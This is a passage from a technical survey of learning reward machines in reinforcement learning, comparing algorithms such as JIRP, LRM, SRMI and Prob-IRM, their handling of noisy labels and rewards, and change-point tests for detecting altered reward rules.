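| A cookie is missing from the room where the machine places it | Does not react, because an empty room earns 0 as predicted | Searches again |
| The robot meets a decoration in the office doorway for the first time | Revises only if the reward differs from the prediction | Searches again, whatever the reward |
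| A button changes how often a move succeeds, but not which labels can follow | Does not react | Does not react |

JIRP fails permanently in the cookie domain because it never encounters a counterexample to its one-state machine. LRM has the opposite problem in the coffee task, where carrying coffee doesn't affect which labels can follow.

LRM can also react to labels that are merely rare. If one label follows another only once in a million steps, the pair will probably not appear in 200,000 random steps. Its first appearance then starts a new search, even if the machine is already the best available. Keeping the old machine unless the new one scores better avoids resetting the policy needlessly, but the agent still has to run the search.

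Corazza and colleagues avoid such false alarms by asking the user which events are impossible. Their algorithm, TCIRL, uses a loop like JIRP's to learn when an environment's behaviour switches, instead of which events earn reward. In one test, a simulated patient's symptoms tend to worsen until the agent visits certain gene sites in the order 1, 2, 1, 4. After that, they tend to improve. The agent can't see the switch, but the user has specified that symptoms can worsen only before it and can improve without medicine only after it. If the learned automaton indicates that the switch has happened and the symptoms then worsen, the automaton must be wrong.

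The second test was a road with traffic lights, where a certain rhythm of light changes permanently increased congestion. In 50 runs of 500,000 steps on each task, TCIRL's final returns averaged 83.6 for the patient and 64.2 for the traffic lights. Q-learning with the correct automaton from the start scored 83.7 and 64.3. In the patient task, all 50 runs found the correct automaton. The agents needed an average of 2.2 revisions with the patient, all within the first 80,000 steps, and 4.6 with the traffic lights, all within the first 29,000. Having to learn the automaton therefore barely reduced the final returns, though these tasks had small automata and perfectly reliable evidence.

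### What each revision costs

Every revision requires a new search. With a million recorded steps, LRM's local search took up to 2.5 minutes on 62 parallel workers. If a hundred unexpected labels each started a search that long, the searches would take about four hours in total.

JIRP can save time by collecting counterexamples and searching for a new machine only once every N episodes, which doesn't affect the convergence theorem. In the office experiments, N was 30 and episodes had up to 1,000 steps, so an agent could follow a machine for almost 30,000 steps after finding the first counterexample to it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the learner saves time by first trying to repair the existing machine by adjusting its rewards, and it runs a full search only if that fails.

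Resetting the policy after a revision slows learning. Corazza and colleagues compared TCIRL, which carries Q-values over to the new automaton, with a version that reset them and restarted exploration after every revision. Over the first 100,000 steps, the version with resets scored 15.5 points lower on average with the patient and 4.5 points lower with the traffic lights. The two versions' final returns were within one point of each other. Resets therefore matter most when revisions are frequent or training time is short.

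Counterfactual updates could also do harm while the machine is wrong, because they spread its errors to many Q-values. In TCIRL's experiments, this effect was small. Counterfactual updates raised TCIRL's average return over the first 100,000 steps by 4.2 points with the patient and 14.8 with the traffic lights, similar to the gains of 3.4 and 16.2 points for an agent with the correct automaton. However, JIRP may be more vulnerable, because its counterfactual updates use rewards from the hypothesis machine, while TCIRL's use rewards that the agent received.

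### When the agent avoids the evidence

A wrong machine can also last a long time because the agent's policy steers the agent away from counterexamples. An agent that exploits its current machine keeps repeating similar paths, so its traces give the machine learner little variety.

Suppose the reward in the office is 0.3 for mail and 1 for coffee, but the agent has only discovered the mail. Its machine predicts 0 for coffee, and its policy goes straight to the mail room. To discover the coffee reward, the agent has to take five particular steps in a row that differ from the ones its policy selects. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes each step with probability 0.025, so it takes all five about once in 100 million attempts. The convergence theorem still holds, but the agent would need far too long to benefit from it.

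In Gaon and Brafman's experiments, agents that had found one reward were strongly biased towards it and had trouble finding others. Ordinary exploration aims to try every action in every state, but a reward that depends on history also requires the agent to try different *sequences* of actions. Random slips can help, because they push the agent off its usual path.

An agent with a correct reward machine can still learn a poor policy if it explores badly. In one test, a cleaning robot could earn two kinds of history-dependent reward. With Q-learning, an agent that had the correct automata from the start settled on a policy that collected only half of these rewards. With R-max, which treats any action the agent hasn't tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, the same agent found the best policy after about 5 million steps.

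Gaon and Brafman suggest occasionally running whole episodes at random instead of taking single random steps. In the mail example, if one episode in ten is completely random, the probability that an episode starts with the five steps is 0.1 × 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about 10,000 times the probability with single random steps, although longer sequences would still be too unlikely to find this way.

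### Exploring to test the machine

A more direct solution is to reward the agent for producing the traces that the machine learner needs. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) does this with an algorithm called AFRAI-RL. It uses L*, which makes queries about particular sequences of labels. In AFRAI-RL, each membership query also includes a sequence of rewards, and the answer is yes or no. For example, one query could be whether the labels {c}, {c}, { }, { }, { }, {o} earn the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

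To answer the query, AFRAI-RL builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label in the query. In this example, the robot gets 1 for reaching the coffee machine, 1 for registering it a second time, and so on, up to a total of 6. It learns to push against the wall at the coffee machine, which it would otherwise do only by accident. The agent keeps separate Q-values for these queries, so they don't interfere with its policy for the real task.

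Some queries have no answer because the environment can't produce the queried label sequence. In the corridor, the robot can't produce {c}, { }, {o}, because there are three cells between the coffee machine and the office. The temporary machine ignores extra labels, so the robot still collects the full query reward by walking to the office, but its trace doesn't answer the query. In the experiments, the agent gave up on a query after 500 episodes and recorded "no". If the queried trace occurs later, AFRAI-RL corrects the answer. Because of this correction, Xu, Wu and colleagues can prove that AFRAI-RL converges to an optimal policy, with the same requirement on episode length as the original JIRP theorem.

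They compared AFRAI-RL with JIRP, LRM and a version of PPO that received a history of past states. JIRP used the exact SAT search this time. The table gives the number of steps taken to reach an optimal policy, averaged over 10 runs. LRM and PPO did not reach one on any task.

| Task | Training limit | AFRAI-RL | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: visit a, b, a, c | 1 million | 0.2 million | Not reached |
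| Office: visit b, c, a repeatedly | 2 million | 1.8 million | Not reached |
| Office: visit c, b, a, b, c, a | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Minecraft-like grid: make a hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | Not reached |
| Minecraft-like grid: make a spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | Not reached |

According to the paper's introduction, its method converges at least 88.8 per cent faster than any baseline. On the third office task, however, 4.0 million steps is about 89 per cent of 4.5 million, a saving of only 11 per cent. JIRP might also have solved the other tasks with more training. LRM's failure is less informative because these tasks reward the order of visits, which has little effect on which labels can come next.

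Active exploration works only if the agent can produce the sequences that L* queries. In Gaon and Brafman's grid, where moves often failed, L* did badly on the task with long sequences. AFRAI-RL also directs exploration only while L* is filling in its table. Once L* produces a complete machine, the agent follows that machine's policy with occasional random steps until a counterexample appears. If that machine misses the coffee reward, the agent must again wait for five unlikely steps in a row.

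## Telling noise from a wrong machine

JIRP treats every trace that its machine can't reproduce as proof that the machine is wrong. This is safe only if the labels and rewards are correct, because an unreliable detector can mislabel a trace so that even a correct machine can't reproduce it.

One false coffee detection is enough to cause trouble. In a fifth trace, added to the four that led to the two-state coffee machine, the robot crosses an empty cell into the office and gets no reward. The coffee detector fires by mistake in the empty cell, so the recorded labels are {c}, {o}, with rewards 0, 0.

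The smallest machine that fits all five traces has three states. Any first step outside the office moves it from the first state to the second, and any second step outside the office moves it to the third, where entering the office earns a reward of 1. This machine counts steps and ignores coffee, so it predicts a reward for a robot that waits two steps and then enters the office without coffee.

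If the robot later makes a real delivery with the labels {c}, {o} and the rewards 0, 1, the two traces contradict each other, so no machine of any size fits both.

### Noisy rewards

Noisy rewards cause the same two problems. If one delivery earns 0.93 and the next earns 1.08, an exact learner finds no machine or invents a state to explain the difference. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider allow for this by changing what the machine outputs. A stochastic reward machine has ordinary states and transitions, but its reward function is

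δᵣ: U × 2^P → O,

where O is a finite set of probability distributions, each over a bounded interval. At every step, the environment draws the reward from the distribution for the current machine state and label. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval has zero width. Two stochastic machines that give the same expected rewards for every label sequence have the same optimal policies, so the learner only has to get the averages right.

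The learner needs a bound ε on the noise, such as a sensor's stated tolerance. A trace fits a machine if every observed reward lies within ε of the mean the machine predicts for it. With ε = 0.2, deliveries that earned 0.85, 0.95 and 1.1 fit any predicted mean from 0.9 to 1.05.

The algorithm, SRMI, extends JIRP's loop:

1. Run an episode of QRM under the hypothesis machine and store the trace.
2. If some reward is more than ε from its predicted mean, add the trace to the counterexamples.
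3. Keep the machine's states and transitions, and look for new means that fit all the counterexamples.
4. If there are none, use an SMT solver to find the smallest machine that fits, with the condition |o(p, σ) − r| ≤ ε in place of o(p, σ) = r.
5. Set each mean to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards recorded for that transition, then reset the Q-values.

The midpoint of the observed rewards keeps the machine consistent with its data, but their average may not. For example, the rewards 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2 have a midpoint of 1.0, which is 0.2 from each of them, while their average of 1.1 is 0.3 from the lowest. If the noise is lopsided, however, the midpoint is a biased estimate of the mean. A variant of SRMI therefore keeps two copies of the machine, one with midpoints for checking traces and one with averages for learning the policy.

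Corazza, Gavran and Neider prove that SRMI converges to a machine with the right expected rewards, and hence to an optimal policy. Besides sufficient exploration and long episodes, the proof requires that any two reward distributions that fit together in an interval of width 2ε have the same mean, so that noise can't hide a real difference. With ε = 0.2, a task that gives a reward of 0.95 to 1.05 for coffee and 1.05 to 1.15 for tea breaks this condition, and the learner may treat the two drinks as the same.

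The experiments compared SRMI with JIRP and with a simpler method that replays each counterexample several times, averages the rewards and runs the usual exact search. In the first task, an agent had to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and sell it at a market with fluctuating prices. Over 10 runs, SRMI reached an optimal policy faster than the averaging method, which replayed each counterexample 20 times. JIRP timed out while trying to build ever larger machines.

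The second task was a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling, in which the condition of the field changed at random. The same trajectory rarely occurred twice, so the averaging method got stuck trying to collect just five samples of one. JIRP timed out again, and SRMI learned the optimal policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks, so tolerating noise did not hurt performance there. But the agent had the correct ε in advance, and the experiments don't show what happens when ε is wrong.

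### Acting on uncertain labels

A wrong label can do more lasting damage than a wrong reward because, even if the machine is correct, it can put the agent in the wrong machine state for the rest of the episode. The agent can keep a *belief*, a probability for each state, instead of committing to one.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through an example on an office grid with 12 × 9 = 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee detector is 99 per cent accurate: it fires with probability 0.99 at a coffee machine and 0.01 elsewhere. When it fires, Bayes' rule gives

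P(coffee | detection) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of all detections are false, because there are so many more cells without coffee. The agent then updates its belief b over machine states:

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ), summed over all u and σ with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′.

If the robot was certain it had no coffee, after one detection it assigns a probability of 0.35 to u₀ ("no coffee") and 0.65 to u₁ ("coffee in hand"). Suppose it now bumps into a wall and stays in the same cell, and the detector fires again.

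| Detections in the same cell | Belief in u₀ | Belief in u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The rule treats each detection as a separate chance to have picked up coffee, although all of them concern one cell. After two detections in that cell, it gives a probability of 0.88, whatever causes the detector's errors. If the errors are independent, the probability should rise to 0.995. If something in the cell causes the same error every time, the second detection adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.65.

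*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identified this flaw. The paper studies agents that know the reward machine but have only an imperfect estimate of the labels, for example from a pretrained neural network. The agent observes the true rewards during training but not afterwards. In the paper's running example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to gold in a cell that holds pyrite. Under the rule above, digging there five times raises its belief that it has gold to 0.99.

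They prove that this kind of problem is equivalent to a partially observable MDP, in which the agent can't directly see the full state, here the pair ⟨s, u⟩. The quality of the label estimates doesn't affect what the best policy is, only how easy that policy is to learn. If the agent sees the full environment state, having the true labels would not change the best behaviour, because they depend only on what the agent already sees and does. If it sees only part of the state, the true labels can give it extra information.

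Li and colleagues compare three ways of tracking the machine state:

- The naive method takes the most likely label as true. In the mining example, it concludes that the robot has gold as soon as it digs in the 0.6 cell, and nothing later corrects this.
- Independent belief updating is the rule above.
- TDM trains a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of one cell are related.

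Given the best possible estimator, all three methods find the right belief when the agent sees the full environment state. Only TDM also does so when the agent sees just part of the state. But TDM needs the true machine states as training targets, so someone has to supply correct labels during training.

### Prob-IRM: learning the machine from uncertain labels

Prob-IRM learns both the reward machine and the policy from noisy labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with tables of Q-values, which required rounding the beliefs to a limited set of values. The 2026 version uses PPO with a neural network that takes the environment state and the belief as input, so it also works in continuous environments.

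Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows whether each episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished, and that only the labels are uncertain. Each recorded trace gives a probability for every event at every step. Prob-IRM samples each event with its probability to produce ten traces without uncertain labels. Suppose the robot delivers coffee after detecting coffee with probability 0.65, and the office detector is perfect. On average, six or seven of the ten samples are {c}, {o} and the rest are just {o}, but all ten are marked as successes.

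ILASP, the rule learner described earlier, then searches for a machine, but it no longer has to explain every example. Each example has a penalty, and ILASP minimises

length of the rules + penalties of the unexplained examples.

The penalties of identical examples are added together, so likely traces count for more. Examples with a rare kind of outcome also get more weight. In the coffee task, ordinary visits to the office produce many unfinished examples with the label {o}. These contradict the few successful examples with that label, and leaving the successful ones unexplained incurs a smaller penalty than choosing a machine that ignores coffee.

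Prob-IRM also generates examples from the current machine by listing the paths to its terminal states and parts of those paths. Without these examples, valid routes might look like noise when their traces become rare, which happens because a trained agent repeats a few good routes. In a water world task that required touching four balls in order, the extra examples made learning substantially faster.

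To decide when to search for a new machine, the agent compares its final belief with the known outcome of the episode. The error is −ln b, where b is the probability of that outcome under the belief. If a delivery occurred and its probability under the belief was 0.65, the error is 0.43. If the probability was 0.1, the error is 2.3. Prob-IRM searches when the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical b of about 0.55. It also waits a minimum number of episodes between searches, and adopts a new machine only if that machine has a better ILASP score.

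The belief also determines the training reward, which is the increase in the probability of "done" minus the increase in the probability of "failed". Shaping adds γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), where b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the step, and Φ(b) is the average potential of the machine states, weighted by b. A state's potential is the number of machine states minus the smallest number of transitions left to "done". In the four-state coffee machine, the potential is 2 for u₀ and 3 for u₁. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.7 for a pickup detected with certainty, −0.2 for a step without coffee, and about 0.39 for the 0.65 detection. The coffee machine of Parac and colleagues also has a direct transition from u₀ to "done", for a label with both coffee and the office. This makes both potentials 3, so shaping rewards a pickup no more than waiting.

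### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives. The first, ISA, also learns a machine with ILASP but treats every detection as correct. The second had a correct handmade machine and tracked a belief over its states. The third was PPO with a recurrent neural network instead of a machine. The noise affected the detector for the first event the task required, or both detectors in the coffee and mail task, and a detection was correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. The highest noise level is milder than it sounds, because on the 108-cell grid above, a detector must be about 99.5 per cent accurate for 80 per cent of its coffee detections to be correct.

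The office tasks used five sets of ten random maps, and the water world tasks used five random seeds.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | As good as the handmade machine | Good only without noise | Never reliable |
| Coffee and mail to office | As good as the handmade machine | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | Reliable at 1 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good only without noise | Failed |
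| Touch red, green, blue in order | Close to the handmade machine | Good only without noise | Much slower |
| Touch red before green, blue at any time | As good as the handmade machine | Good only without noise | Slower |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solved at all noise levels | Failed even without noise | No progress |

Prob-IRM took longer than the handmade machine on the office tasks because it had to find a machine first. We can learn little about noise from ISA's failure on the last task, because its search ran out of time after the experimenters collected many traces in parallel and gave it all the conflicting ones at once.

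When the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the correct handmade machine, so the correct machine is not always the most useful one under noise. With the handmade machine, the probability that the task is done rises a little at every step, because the detectors might have just missed both a coffee machine and the office. The algorithm ends an episode once the belief in the terminal states reaches 0.5, so some episodes stopped too early. The learned machine happened to accumulate this probability more slowly.

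Long tasks are harder. When the agent had to visit locations in order at the highest noise level, it did well with up to three locations, worse with four and badly with five. If each of five detections is right with probability 0.8, all five are right only about a third of the time, so the agent gets few correct examples of success. Noise also makes the searches take longer. For the four-location task, ILASP used 0.2 per cent of the total running time without noise. At the highest noise level, it used 27 per cent on average and 75 per cent in the worst case.

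A learner that may leave examples unexplained can also mistake a real rule for noise. Parac and colleagues construct a case with perfect detectors, where the task is to visit A or B. ILASP minimises a total to which each transition in the machine adds 6 and each unexplained example adds its penalty. The penalties of all the examples add up to 10. After one visit to A, ILASP learns that A succeeds. After one visit to B, each example has a penalty of 5, which is less than the 6 that a transition for B would add, so ILASP leaves B unexplained. After another visit to B, the penalties for B add up to more than 6, and the new machine accepts B but not A. If the agent keeps alternating, the machine keeps switching forever, but less and less often. The first few switches take two more traces each, but the hundredth machine takes about 500 million. This is unlikely to matter in practice, but it means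 that Prob-IRM is not guaranteed to converge, while ISA, which must explain every example, is.

### Learning which places carry which events

Prob-IRM treats the detector's accuracy as fixed and does not learn which events occur in which places. Verginis and colleagues, whose coffee example showed that one wrong label can make it impossible for any machine to fit, try to correct the labels. Their agent keeps a probability for each pair of cell and event, such as "there is coffee in cell 7", and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reading.

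Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that a cell has coffee, and its detector is 90 per cent accurate. Each detection multiplies the odds by 9, and each reading of no coffee divides them by 9. After two detections and one reading of no coffee, the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. This calculation is right if errors are independent between readings, but it can't correct a detector that always makes the same error in that cell.

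The agent keeps two versions of these beliefs. The running version changes at every step. The working version supplies the labels for QRM and for the machine search, and an event counts as present if its probability there is at least 0.5. After each episode, the algorithm measures how much the two versions differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure for comparing probability distributions. If the total over all cells and events reaches a threshold, the running version replaces the working one, and the agent discards its machine, its Q-values and its counterexamples, whose labels came from the old beliefs. Otherwise, the agent revises the machine as JIRP does.

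In the first test, the agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen, in 75 floor plans of real houses with five runs each. Depending on which of four sensor models it used, the agent took a median of 40,100 to 48,900 steps to learn the task and replaced its working beliefs an average of 1.6 to 6.6 times. Without belief updates, the median was 189,900 steps, even with the 12 abandoned plans excluded.

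A grid task with coffee, mail and an office gave similar results. The median was between 737,600 and 818,300 steps for every sensor model, including those with a perfect detector and an always-wrong detector. The always-wrong detector did no harm because the agent knew it was always wrong and could invert its readings. A detector that fires equally often with and without coffee would give the agent no information about whether coffee is present.

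These results depend on generous assumptions. The agent knew how accurate its sensors were, and the algorithm gives it a reading for every cell at every step. Its beliefs settled after about 500 steps, long before it had learned a policy. A robot that can sense only its own cell would need much longer for its beliefs to settle. The convergence theorem also assumes that the estimated labels become correct after finitely many episodes, which is the hardest part of the problem. Searches for machines with more than seven states also took unreasonably long.

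### How a lasting change can pass for noise

SRMI, Prob-IRM and the method of Verginis and colleagues all assume one fixed truth and treat departures from it as error. A rule change differs from noise mainly in its timing. Noise is spread over the whole record, while a rule change separates old outcomes from new ones. But SRMI's midpoints, Prob-IRM's example weights and the third method's beliefs about places do not depend on the order of the data, so they can't reflect this difference. The cases below follow from the algorithms, not from experiments.

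Suppose SRMI uses ε = 0.2 because another reward in the task is that noisy, while the reward for delivering coffee varies between 0.95 and 1.05. The machine predicts a reward of 1 for each delivery. Then the reward for coffee falls.

| New payment | Response of SRMI |
|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | None, because every reward is within 0.2 of the prediction |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | It lowers the prediction to about 0.9, halfway between the old and new payments, and leaves it there |
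| 0.45 to 0.55 | No single mean fits; it adds states, or finds no machine if an old and a new counterexample have the same labels |

The smaller cuts are therefore the ones that SRMI absorbs. Its convergence proof explicitly relies on the environment's machine staying fixed.

Prob-IRM records only success and failure, so it would miss all three cuts. If the office began to require mail as well as coffee, Prob-IRM would eventually react, but slowly. Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 episodes since its last search, each with a belief of 0.95 in the correct outcome. After the change, it still ends each delivery with a belief of 0.95 in "done", but the task is unfinished, so each episode has an error of 3.0. The average error rises above 0.6 only after about 2,300 such episodes. If the rule changed at only one of ten offices that the robot visits equally often, the average would stay below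 0.35 and never trigger a search.

In the meantime, the agent's training reward comes from the old machine, so it keeps getting better at the old task. It also stops each episode at the office, where the old machine marks the task as finished, so it never discovers that adding mail would earn the reward. When the search starts, thousands of old traces and the examples generated from the old machine count against the new rule.

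The method of Verginis and colleagues has no special way to handle the new mail requirement. The requirement doesn't change where the coffee and the office are, so the agent's beliefs about them stay the same, and it keeps its old counterexamples, as JIRP does. The method can in principle detect that the coffee machine has moved, but Verginis and colleagues leave events that change over time to future work. With a detector that is 90 per cent accurate, the odds that the old cell has coffee fall after the move at the same average rate as they rose before it. An agent that took 100,000 readings of that cell before the move therefore needs roughly another 100,000 before it stops expecting coffee there.

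## When the reward rules change: detection and outdated experience

Suppose the robot has delivered coffee to the office for months, and then the coffee has to go to the guard's desk instead. The trace {c}, {o} earned rewards of 0, 1 before the change and earns 0, 0 after it. No reward machine fits both traces, because the same labels earn different rewards. Cossu and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a robot earns 10 for touching an object and is later punished for touching it.

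The agent has to notice that the rule has changed, and then decide which of its records still hold.

### What the published learners would do

The behaviour described here follows from the published algorithms, not from experiments.

JIRP still has the trace of the robot's first delivery, because that delivery contradicted a machine that predicted no reward. In the five-cell corridor, the stored labels are {c}, { }, { }, { }, {o}. They come from the shortest route, which the trained robot takes almost every time. Its first delivery after the change therefore repeats the stored labels with a different final reward, and the SAT search of Xu and colleagues never ends.

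On a larger map, the labels in the first failed delivery may differ slightly from those in the old trace, for example by one extra empty step. A machine that gives no reward when the extra step occurs can then fit both traces. But it still predicts a reward for the exact sequence in the old trace, so the policy steers the robot towards that sequence. Once the robot reproduces it and earns nothing, the stored traces contradict each other.

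LRM starts a search for a new machine only when it sees an unexpected label. If its current machine tracks the coffee and a failed delivery produces no such label, LRM keeps predicting a reward of 1 at the office, and QRM keeps training the robot to make unrewarded deliveries. Even if an unrelated label starts a search, the old data still dominate the averages that Toro Icarte and colleagues use as rewards. With 1,000 rewarded deliveries in the old data and 25 unrewarded ones in the new trace, the predicted reward falls only to 0.98.

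L* has a different problem because it doesn't repeat a query it has already asked. Suppose its observation table contains a 1 in the row for {c} and the column for {o}. When the robot delivers coffee and earns nothing, L* receives {c}, {o} as a counterexample and adds the prefixes of that sequence to its table. But the row for {c} is already there, so L* doesn't check the entry again. The wrong 1 stays, and the next machine makes the same wrong prediction.

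Learners that use ILASP without tolerating noise fail in the same way as JIRP. These learners include *FORM* (2025), which learns reward machines with first-order logic on their transitions.

### The latest answer or the most frequent one

*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem with L* and its relatives to the way they store data. These algorithms keep their observations inside the structure from which they build the machine, so after a contradiction they have to rebuild everything and repeat many queries.

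The CEAL framework puts a component called the Reviser between the learner and the system. The Reviser stores every observation in a tree. When a new observation contradicts the tree, the Reviser updates the tree and restarts the learner. It then answers the learner's queries from the tree wherever it can, so the restart requires no repeated tests.

The Reviser can resolve a contradiction by keeping either the most recent answer or the most frequent one. Ferreira and colleagues recommend keeping the most recent answer when the system can change and the most frequent when answers are noisy. The coffee task shows why neither rule is enough when change and noise can both occur. Suppose the robot's reward sensor misreads one delivery in twenty, in either direction, and the robot has made 10,000 deliveries before the change.

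- With the most recent answer, the robot usually learns of the change after one delivery. But before the change, it also believes every misreading until the next correct one.
- With the most frequent answer, misreadings do no harm. But the record holds about 9,500 rewards and 500 failures, so the robot needs another 10,000 deliveries before failures outnumber rewards.

Keeping the most recent answer also leaves some outdated data behind, because the Reviser removes only what a new observation directly contradicts. Suppose the robot now earns nothing for {c}, {o}, but an old trace in which {c}, { }, {o} earned 1 remains in the tree. Together, the two traces describe a machine in which coffee counts only after a delay. The robot has to repeat {c}, { }, {o} to remove the error.

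Ferreira and colleagues tested CEAL on 36 models of real systems, with 4 to 66 states, in over 18,000 combinations of settings. It found the correct model in 95.5 per cent of runs, compared with 79.5 per cent for the standard approach, which repeats each query and takes a majority vote. They ran all these tests with noise in a fixed system and left testing on a changing system to future work.

### How many failures are enough

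A change-point test estimates whether recent failures come from a rule change or from noise. With the sensor above, a delivery appears to fail with probability 0.05 under the old rule and 0.95 under the new one, so an apparent failure is 19 times as likely after a change. Suppose the prior chance that the rule has changed is 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, each apparent failure multiplies the odds of a change by 19.

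| Failures in a row | Odds of a change | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 4 | 130 | 99% |

A success divides the odds by 19, so one success after two failures brings them back to 0.02. This calculation assumes that any change came before the first failure. Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change before each delivery raises the odds after three failures only slightly, to 7.3.

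The *cumulative-sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up the same evidence as logarithms. After each delivery it updates a score S:

S ← max(0, S + log(probability after a change / probability before a change))

A failure adds log 19, or about 2.94, to the score, and a success subtracts the same amount. With an alarm threshold of 8, three failures in a row from a score of 0 raise the alarm. Without the floor at 0, 10,000 successful deliveries would build up a large negative score that thousands of failures would have to cancel. Using the most frequent answer has the same problem.

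CUSUM in this form needs to know how often deliveries fail after a change. The *Page–Hinkley* test compares each reward xᵢ with the running average x̄ᵢ instead. To detect a fall, it computes

mₜ = Σ (x̄ᵢ − xᵢ − δ), summed over all episodes i up to t,

and raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold H. The tolerance δ makes the test ignore small declines. Suppose the robot has averaged 0.95 over 100 deliveries, with δ = 0.1, H = 2 and the sum at its lowest value. Three failures then raise it by 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, for a total of 2.49, and the third triggers the alarm. But if deliveries had always earned exactly 1 and the reward then fell to 0.9, this test would never react, because the fall is no larger than the tolerance.

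*Bayesian online change-point detection* keeps a probability for each possible length of time since the last change. Each new observation raises the probability of the lengths whose data predicted it best. The method also estimates when the change happened, which helps the agent decide which traces to discard.

### False alarms and delay

A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The table shows this trade-off for a robot with the same sensor that reports a change after a fixed number of failures in a row.

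| Failures required | Average deliveries before a false alarm | Average deliveries to detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 4.6 |

Each extra failure costs the robot about one more delivery of delay and makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. This favourable trade depends on how clearly the change shows in the data. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound on the delay. If the probability of a false alarm is at most p, then for small p the expected delay is at least roughly

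log(1/p) / KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the observations are after the change. For the sensor above, KL is 2.65, so with p = 0.001 no test can average fewer than about 2.6 deliveries.

Suppose the robot serves ten offices equally often and the rule changes at only one. The overall failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.14, KL falls to about 0.06, and the bound rises to 118 deliveries. A reward machine allows a better design, with a separate test for each entry in its tables, so that evidence from the affected office isn't mixed with results from the other nine. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 0.001, each of the ten tests has to use p = 0.0001, which requires at least 3.5 deliveries to that office, or about 35 in total. Separate tests also show which part of the machine is wrong.

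### Falling returns and wrong predictions

Many detectors monitor the agent's return, but the return can also change because the agent is learning. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) removes this effect with importance sampling. The method takes two batches of episodes from different stages of training and reweights both to estimate the return of one common policy. If the estimates differ significantly, the environment has probably changed. A CUSUM test then combines these comparisons over time.

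The common policy must resemble both of the policies that produced the data, or a few episodes get very large weights. In a simple number-guessing task with no change, the test gave false alarms 4.6 per cent of the time with a well-chosen common policy and 16.9 per cent with a badly chosen one.

An agent with a reward machine can avoid this reweighting by monitoring the machine's prediction errors, because a correct machine predicts the right reward for every label sequence, whatever policy produced it. Monitoring the return as well would help the agent identify the kind of change. If the return falls but the predictions remain correct, the likely cause is something like a blocked corridor, and the machine needs no repair. If the predictions fail, either the reward rules or the detectors have changed. This approach follows from the definition of a reward machine, but the experiments described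 here did not include it.

Neither signal reveals a change in rewards that the agent never collects. If the guard starts giving a reward of 5 for tea, a robot that carries only coffee will not find out. In a fixed environment, an agent can try apparently poor actions less and less often, but *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) points out that a changing environment requires continued exploration. If the robot tries tea in one episode out of 100, it takes 100 episodes on average to discover the new reward. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. A robot whose rules may always change again faces such a problem.

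### Tests of change detection without reward machines

MORPHIN, from *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (January 2026), combines Q-learning with a Page–Hinkley test on the total reward of each episode. When the test detects a change, the agent returns to fully random exploration and then gradually reduces it again. It keeps its Q-values but replaces them faster when they are badly wrong, using the learning rate

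α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^−(|error| − k)),

where the error is the difference between the Q-learning target and the current estimate.

In the main experiment, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid had to reach a goal that gave a reward of 100. The goal switched between two opposite corners every 300 episodes, over 1,500 episodes. The baseline was Q-learning with a fixed learning rate and exploration that only decreased. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

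| | MORPHIN | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to converge, first change | 136 | 256 |
| Episodes to converge, second change | 175 | Did not converge |
| Episodes to converge, third change | 168 | Did not converge |
| Total steps | 23,292 | 40,684 |

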